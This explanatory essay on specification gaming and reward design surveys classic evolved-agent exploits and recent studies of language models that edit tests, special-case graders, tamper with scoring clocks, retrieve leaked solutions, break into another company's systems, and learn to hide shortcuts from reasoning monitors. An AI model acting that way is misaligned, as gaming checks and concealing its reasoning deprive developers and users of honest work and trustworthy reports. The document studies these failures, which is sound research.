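| Design a lens system | The formal optical requirements | One lens was over 20 metres thick | Missing condition |

The boat race belongs with the soccer robot, and the flipped Lego brick with the jumping creature.

The sorting test checked only that no number in the output was larger than the one after it. An empty list passes because it has no neighbouring numbers, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction. The test should also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Together, the two conditions define sorting completely, so even a task with a short, exact definition can have a specification gap if the test omits part of that definition.

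The Road Runner agent resembles the coffee robot that broke a decoration to end the episode and stop the penalties. A program can also avoid a loss by keeping the game from ending. PlayFun, which played old Nintendo games, paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose.

Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes on a cable that catches planes on an aircraft carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, after which they rolled over to zero. The evolved software braked so violently that the simulator recorded the force as zero, which counted as no stress on the pilot.

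Peter Krcah tried two ways of scoring creatures on jumping, and both went wrong. He first used the greatest height each creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still. He then used the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. Some scores rose nearly tenfold because a creature with a heavy head on a long pole could kick off, fall head first and swing its foot into the air.

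A better measure would take the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment, and then the highest value over the run. If $h_i(t)$ is the height of block $i$ at time $t$, this is

$$\max_t \,\min_i\, h_i(t).$$

The table compares the three measures. The first creature is like most of Krcah's, and the heights of the other two are invented.

| Creature | Centre of gravity | Block that started lowest | Lowest block at each moment |
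|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 100 cm tower, stands still | 50 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy top, flips over | about 60 cm | about 70 cm | about 0 cm |

The jumper ranks first only in the last column. Even that measure may have a loophole, since a tall creature with light legs could score by pulling its feet up and falling.

The organisms that played dead got past two versions of a test meant to stop mutations from speeding up replication. After each mutation, Charles Ofria measured the mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that recognised them and stopped replicating. Ofria then drew the inputs from the same random distribution as outside the test, and organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their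 replication. Roughly, a mutant that performs such a task with probability $p$ passes the test with probability $1-p$ and later benefits a fraction $p$ of the time. The product $p(1-p)$ is highest at $p = 0.5$, so a mutant that behaves at random does better than one that is always fast or always slow. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates in the real population.

### What the cases have in common

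In each case, the designer hadn't anticipated the behaviour that earned the high score, and that behaviour was often easier than the real task. Lehman and colleagues observe that people write software tests with human programmers in mind. No human programmer would repair a sorting program by making it return an empty list, so a test that checks only order works well enough on human work. In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, such a test is a correlated proxy, with human work as the base policy.

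Experts are especially likely to leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. For example, one lens system met every formal requirement and scored twice as well as the designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal, but it contained a 20-metre lens, which anyone who builds cameras would have rejected on sight.

Little in the scores pointed to a problem, except that they were suspiciously good. Feldt investigated because his results came too early, and Krcah discovered the flip by watching the creatures. It therefore makes sense to look closely at sudden improvements, although this won't catch gaming that raises the score only a little.

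The first repair often failed as well, as it did with the jumping creatures and the organisms that played dead. In another project, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. People are more likely to tell a story with several rounds of failure and repair, however, so failed first repairs are probably overrepresented in the catalogues.

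### Tests, checkers and rubrics

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code and solve problems, and much of the reward comes from three kinds of written specification. A unit test runs code on a particular input and compares the result with an expected value. An answer checker compares a final answer with a stored one. A rubric lists criteria for what a good response should contain, and another language model usually judges whether the response meets them.

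Suppose the reward for a function $f$ is 1 if it passes all of $n$ unit tests, each with an input $x_i$ and an expected output $y_i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$r(f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, n,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A function that works on every input earns a reward of 1, but so does one that hard-codes the expected outputs for the $n$ test inputs. The earlier argument about labels also applies to test results. Adding tests narrows the gap between passing the tests and being correct, but no finite set of tests can close it when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

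An answer checker has the same weakness about method, since a copied answer and a worked-out one look identical to it. It also depends on the stored answers being safe. In one early experiment with GenProg, the program-repair system behind the empty list, a candidate program deleted the files of correct outputs. The comparison then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. (By the definitions used earlier, this is closer to reward tampering.)

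A rubric can express conditions that are hard to test by running code, such as "the explanation is clear". It resembles a reward machine whose propositions are in plain English and whose detector is a language model, so it can fail through its vocabulary or its detector. There is less public evidence about rubrics than about tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts the closest case, in which a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and their responses were used to train later models, which also became fixated on goblins. That reward came from a model rather than a written rubric, but a rubric with a line for playfulness could presumably go wrong in the same way.

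### When the tests contradict the request

It is usually hard to tell from a test score whether a model solved the task or exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It uses 103 self-contained coding problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. A language model altered the tests so that they contradicted the written request, either by changing one expected value (the "one-off" version) or by adding a second test that required a different result for the same input (the "conflicting" version).

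The instructions told models to follow the written request, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The correct score was therefore 0%, and any pass meant that the model had violated the request. For the SWE-bench tasks, the original correct repair and an empty one were also run against the altered tests. Tasks that either repair passed were removed, which eliminated 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones.

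GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models changed the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that gave the expected results only when it was being tested.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions. The table shows how often GPT-5 cheated on conflicting tasks.

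| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop also reduced cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but it reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for all models but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved that performance and stopped models from editing them, but didn't stop the other cheating methods. Letting models resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

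These percentages aren't estimates of how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The loosest instructions also asked the model to "pass all tests", so a model that cheated under them was following one part of a contradictory request. This explains at most part of the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed those words. The models presumably treated passing the tests as the goal even when not told to pass them.

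Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. They suggest that a model has to understand a large piece of software before it can find a shortcut.

Two language models checked transcripts for cheating. They caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case that a monitor missed, the cheating model had said its change was for "backward compatibility". A written justification can therefore mislead a monitor.

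### Asking a model not to cheat

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating on its tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. On one kind of task, some models interfered with the clock used for scoring. METR also tried several wordings of a prompt, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
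|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the additions helped much. The figures are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with about 20 attempts per prompt. If so, 80% and 95% differ by only three attempts, which is too small a difference to show that mentioning the designer's intentions made things worse.

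In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, the strictest instructions almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on the simpler tasks. The models and tasks were different, so the wording may not explain the result. But METR's additions were mostly prohibitions, while the strict instructions gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and explain the faulty test. The success of the option to ask for a person also suggests that having an alternative helps. A coffee robot that can report that the decorations block every route doesn't have to choose between breaking them and standing still, provided its specification makes reporting worthwhile.

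### What training on exploitable tests does

If cheating passes a test during training, the training makes cheating more likely, which Rogero describes as almost true by definition. When developers of the Qwen models blocked one route to leaked solutions, their coding agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied what a model does when the grading program rewards something different from what the user wants. They trained o3 on statements about what users and developers preferred and what the grading program rewarded, then observed which it followed. The model strongly favoured what the grading program rewarded, increasingly so as reinforcement learning continued.

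The harm may also extend beyond the task. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model invented documents that described ways to hack rewards, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from the company's own production training. The model got worse on all six tests of other bad behaviour from around the time hacking succeeded in more than 2% of episodes, which the researchers defined as the start of hacking. It did not get worse on these tests in a comparison run that used the same environments but penalised hacking.

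According to Rogero, the bad behaviour included deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Because the researchers had taught the model about the hacks beforehand, the study doesn't establish how soon an ordinary model would find them. It is better evidence about what happens once a model does, and it suggests that a gap in a unit test can lead to more than bad code.

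Telling the model during training that hacking the tests was allowed worked better. The model then broke no instruction when it exploited a test, so training didn't reward it for disobedience. This leaves the faulty test in place but removes the conflict between the test and the request. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why it works, and that later research found gaps in the protection.

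### Rates reported in 2026

Unlike the catalogues, recent studies of coding agents count attempts, so they can report rates. Rogero collects several.

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark | About 80% included an attempt to hack the reward |
| Cursor, a maker of coding software | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | 63% retrieved a known solution |
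| Transluce, a research group | Transcripts of people using coding agents | Nearly 2% contained severe cases of overstating success or evading oversight |

The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. METR's figure counts attempts on tasks from one unfinished benchmark, while Transluce's counts only severe cases in real use. Cursor's figure depends on the judgment of another model, which reviewed 731 runs, and on what the task was for. A programmer at work would often be glad if an assistant looked up an existing fix, but on a benchmark the same behaviour defeats the purpose. The tests give both the same score, so whether it was cheating depends on the intended objective.

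In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. A checker that evaluates only the final answer gives full marks for a stolen one, and a test's designer wouldn't think to include a rule against attacking other companies.

The tests may not be the only cause of cheating. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models that cheat more as agents also tend to make up plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The correlation could reflect a general tendency to bluff, or how much each developer cares about both problems.

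The rates are also changing. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 shouldn't be applied to their successors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon rarely tried to game its grading during training.

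### A penalty in the wrong place

Dragan and Popa also describe a mistake in one of Google's own written encodings. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or programs can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

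In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

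If the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and the signs of hacking rose in proportion to the shortcuts, it would take 126 in the same batch at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop is much larger because it counts telltale words, and the model apparently used fewer of them even when it did mention a shortcut. Anyone who judged the penalty by those words would have thought it was working well.

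In a similar run that no longer based the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because ordinary training also rewards shortcuts that succeed.

The fault is the same as with Krcah's jumping creatures, whose score followed one block instead of the whole body. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but they based the penalty on the reasoning text, where the model sometimes mentioned them. This also made the mistake harder to discover, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can't find a shortcut there if the model no longer mentions it. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

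## Revising a specification and reading it as evidence of intent

When a robot breaks a vase, its designer can treat the written reward as a faulty definition of the task and patch it, or treat it only as evidence about a task that nobody has fully stated. In the second case, the robot's program can try to work out what the designer probably meant.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward within the past year, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen had judged the reward by watching the trained agent, while only two had scored example trajectories. Seven had changed the reward because the agent found a loophole.

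### Trial and error in a small grid

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 researchers and students with reinforcement-learning experience design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a task set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

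A simple reward function works, giving the agent 1 whenever it isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants wrote something more elaborate.

The food and water moved to new corners for each agent, and the reward had to work for every layout. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked how much an agent following it ate. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards gave the right policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 people (53%) had written a reward that misranked outcomes in at least one layout.

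One of these rewards gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stands at the water and drinks earns about 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth between food and water earns an average of about 0.62 per step, so the agent eats. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often gets thirsty before it arrives, and the average drops to about 0.39, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

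Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by rating how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. The numbers above are sensible as ratings, since being hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty. The gap arises because the agent can keep collecting a middling reward.

Many participants also tuned the reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode, so some of the 15 cases may be mild, but others were not. One person discarded a reward with which an algorithm averaged about 28 such steps per episode and submitted one with which it averaged 0.2.

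In a separate test without people, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. The rankings for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. These scores depend on both how fast an agent learns and which behavior the reward ranks highest, as do the learning curves that designers look at. A designer who sees a poor curve may therefore change a correct reward into a wrong one.

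The study used one small grid with a known true score, and most participants were students. But harder tasks give a designer more ways to make mistakes, so the 53% figure probably isn't unusually high.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

A designer can check a reward without training an agent, by comparing its ranking of trajectories with a person's. The eight checks in the driving audit did this by hand for a few outcomes. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which gave 0.67 for the driving example near the start, turns the comparison into a score. Its full form also handles ties:

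$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs ranked the same way by the reward and the person, $Q$ is the number ranked in opposite ways, $X$ is the number tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only for the person.

The table lists four runs of the coffee robot from best to worst in the designer's view, with their returns under three penalties for breaking the vase. The designer would rather go without coffee than lose the vase. The runs follow the routes used earlier, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and any breakage at step 4.

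| Run | No penalty | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivered, vase intact | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Robot stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee delivered, vase broken | 0.430 | 0.234 | −0.226 |
| No coffee, vase broken | 0 | −0.197 | −0.656 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.18** | **0.67** | **1** |

With no penalty, the reward orders three pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and it ties the remaining pair at zero, so the coefficient is $(3-2)/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.18$. The penalty of 0.3 is large enough to make the robot go around the vase, and a designer who watched it would see nothing wrong. The coefficient is still below 1 because the reward ranks delivering with a broken vase above standing still. If someone blocked the detour, the robot would break the vase.

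The runs have to start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping can otherwise change the ranking, and with it the score. The runs also need to vary. If none included a broken vase, all three rewards in the table would score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 such runs closely matched scores based on 1,200.

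In a study of the coefficient, 11 practitioners chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty after seeing a ranking of 12 runs that stood in for an expert's. They chose correctly 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also had a plot of the two rankings. They also found the work much less demanding with the coefficient. But the ranking they saw came from the task's true score, so it contained no mistakes, and the study didn't count the time a real expert would need to produce one.

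Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a harder test in which eleven practitioners chose eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, guided by one person's preferences between pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five people's rewards.

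The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), but it depends on very few people. The five people without the coefficient had a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20. Allowing for rounding, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient didn't save much work, since people who saw it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly, so that people supply only the comparisons.

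The lander study assumed that the eight features were enough to express the objective. If a feature is missing, a low coefficient can reveal a disagreement that no choice of weights will fix.

### Letting a language model do the patching

Eureka, a system published in 2024, hands the patching to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes its loop:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, and writes a batch of reward functions in Python.
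2. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each reward.
3. The program keeps the reward whose agent got the best score on the task.
4. The language model receives a summary of how each term of that reward behaved during training, and writes the next batch.

In one run on a button-pressing task, the eight rewards in the first batch produced agents with success rates from 0% to 89%.

Later systems change parts of this loop. CARD trains an agent on a new reward only if the reward ranks stored successes above stored failures, a test similar to the alignment coefficient. REvolve keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one. RDA replaces the task score with a vision-language model's evaluation of frames from a video of the agent.

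The same paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that reimplements 14 such methods. It compares six of them on simulated robot tasks and finds few clear differences, although REvolve did best overall. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. Further rounds helped less and less, probably because the language model was mostly adjusting coefficients by then.

The researchers also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the hand-designed reference reward that comes with the task, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. They tested 40 combinations of method and task on Meta-World, a suite of robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one combination and rose in ten, although the agents' performance improved. The loop finds rewards that train good agents without recovering the reference reward. Some of these rewards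 may be tuned to the learning algorithm, like those of Booth's participants.

A loop that selects rewards by score will also exploit any gap in the score. To check for this, two of the paper's authors watched clips of trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so naturally. In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned about as much. The fault is therefore in the reference reward, not the learning algorithm.

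In Assistax, a suite of care tasks, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The next table compares the raters' judgements of task completion with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Suite | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Correlation |
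|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations have nearly opposite explanations. In Assistax the people were too generous, because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. In HumanoidBench the score was too generous, because it rewards upright forward movement that nobody would call walking. So watching a video is a good way to catch a strange gait and a poor way to catch a dangerous force. (The 0.26 is also a shaky number. It covers only two tasks, and nearly all the human ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate.)

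The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't be used to determine how often such failures occur. On the clips they both saw, their ratings agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). But hardly anyone would dispute that the backward hopping and the force of 3 kilonewtons are failures, and these are enough to show that a high score can hide a specification gap.

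Replacing the human raters with a vision-language model doesn't solve this. The model's ratings of high-scoring agents were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A loop that relies on such a judge gets its least accurate ratings when the agents are already good.

### What a written reward is evidence of

Patching starts after somebody has noticed a problem. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try to prevent the problem before it first occurs. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but she never thought about lava, so the reward has no penalty for it. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward literally, it drives straight across.

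Their method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour *in the training environment*, where the true reward decides what counts as good. Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a trajectory $\xi$, such as its number of steps and of grass squares, and let $w$ be the true weights, so that the true return is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer writes weights $\tilde w$. In the training environment $\tilde M$, these produce behaviour with average features $\tilde\phi$. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is then

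$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{v} \exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi_v),$$

where the sum runs over every reward $v$ that she might have written, and $\beta$ is again the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

Suppose the training map offers a direct route of six steps, four of them on grass, and a detour of ten steps on dirt. Every step carries a penalty of 1. Grass carries either no extra penalty or an extra penalty of 2 per square, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The true return is therefore −6 or −14 for the direct route and −10 for the detour. The designer's written reward makes the robot take the detour.

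To simplify the calculation, suppose she could have written only two rewards, one for each route, and let $\beta = 0.5$. If grass didn't matter, she would have chosen the reward for the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$. If grass did matter, the probability would have been 0.88. So the posterior probability that grass matters is 0.88.

The calculation gives no information about lava. No route on the training map touches lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward she might have written. The weight for lava drops out of both the numerator and $Z(w)$, so its posterior equals its prior. The zero in her written reward isn't evidence that lava is harmless, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in her tests.

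The program can make this inference only because it is given the environment where the designer tested the reward. In their theorem on catastrophes, Marklund and colleagues assume that once the true reward is fixed, the written one carries no further information about the environment. This assumption rules out the link that inverse reward design uses between a written reward and the environment where it worked.

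### Planning cautiously

The robot still has to act under this uncertainty. Suppose a new map has a five-step route that crosses three lava squares and a nine-step route that avoids them. The weight for a lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

| Route | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −35 | −5 | 25 | −5 | −35 |
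| Round it | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average return crosses the lava, just as it would under the written reward. Averaging over the weights discards the uncertainty, because only the mean weight matters, and that is still zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a sample of weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

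$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

This robot avoids anything that did not appear in training, which could include a pot of gold. The paper acknowledges this limitation and predicts that asking the designer questions will eventually work better than avoiding everything new.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, just as a side-effect penalty needs a baseline. Adding the same amount to a feature for every route can change which route has the best worst case, though it never changes which has the best average. If the starting state counts as zero under every candidate reward, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the behaviour from training counts as zero, the robot looks for routes like the ones it took in training. Using training behaviour as the reference point did best in the paper's comparison, although it must have helped that the test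 maps closely resembled the training maps.

In the simplest tests, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. In another test, each robot had two sensors whose readings matched on every square in training but conflicted on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The literal robot tended to go to the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one.

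A more realistic version had no lava feature, only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Many different weightings of those readings give similar rewards for dirt, grass and targets but different rewards for lava, and this difference was enough to make the robot avoid lava. The robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target.

### When the assumption fails

Booth's study is a rough test of the assumption that the written reward works in training. At least 11 of the 30 participants wrote a reward that produced the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners but not when they were in opposite corners. If these participants had tested only the adjacent layout, inverse reward design would describe them well, and a robot with a record of their tests could reasonably treat the reward as uncertain in other layouts. Booth and colleagues count this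 as support for inverse reward design.

Another five participants' rewards failed even in the adjacent layout. If the best policy under such a reward is to drink forever, the method treats constant drinking as evidence of what the designer wanted. A low $\beta$ weakens this inference but still assumes that mistakes are random. The participants' mistakes were systematic, since most of them rated states and forgot that rewards add up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list such errors as future work.

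Systematic errors do more damage when a program combines several rewards. Ratner and colleagues use one reward per environment and assume that the designer's choices are independent given the true reward. In the grass example, three environments with the same evidence each would raise the probability from 0.88 to 0.998. If a single misconception caused all three choices, the robot would be almost certain of something false.

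How designers work also makes the assumption less realistic. The designer in the model predicts nearly optimal behaviour under her reward, but in practice she watches the behaviour her learning algorithm produces. If she tunes the reward to that algorithm, the result is partly evidence about the algorithm as well as about her intent.

### Features that no weight can express

The posterior can only contain rewards that the prior allows, so the set of possible rewards must include one close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) otherwise assumes little about that set beyond having a prior over it and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of these amounts. Yellow is red plus green, so the reward for a yellow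 target equals the reward for red lava plus the reward for green grass. If lava is worth −10 and grass −1, the target is worth −11. No choice of weights can give the target a positive reward while giving lava and grass negative ones.

The same limit applies to simple reward machines and formulas, which can't distinguish histories with the same labels. If the labelling function doesn't record a broken decoration, even the worst-case candidate reward doesn't penalise it, so uncertainty about weights gives no protection. The raw sensor readings worked in the lava test because they contained the difference that the classifier removed.

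### Asking about the right environments

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, combine the two approaches. The designer patches her reward as usual, but the program treats every version as evidence and chooses the environment that she looks at next. It picks the environment $M$ with the largest expected drop in uncertainty about the true weights:

$$H(w \mid \text{rewards so far}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{rewards so far, and her reward for } M)\big],$$

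where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A map on which every plausible reward picks the same route tells the program nothing. A map with lava across the short route tells it a lot.

They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the left lane. Some designers were given environments chosen by the program, while others were given random ones or the most crowded ones available. The program's choices led to rewards with the fewest violations of seven criteria, which included avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Crowding was a poor guide to where a reward would fail. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. The program also found near misses that broke none of the seven criteria.

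The method lets the designer add a feature partway through, which inverse reward design alone does not. The program then recomputes the posterior from all the rewards she has written so far. But suppose an early environment contained a vase, the robot broke it, and she didn't notice. When she later adds a feature for vases, the formula counts that run as behaviour she approved of, and so as evidence that vases don't matter much.

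The designer also has to encounter a problem before she can add the feature that addresses it. The program in He and Dragan's work could vary only the starting positions of cars and obstacles, so it could propose a surprising arrangement of traffic cones but could not introduce a new kind of object, such as a cyclist. They write that the method works best when the development environments include everything the robot will encounter after deployment, and that obtaining a realistic set of environments is an open problem.
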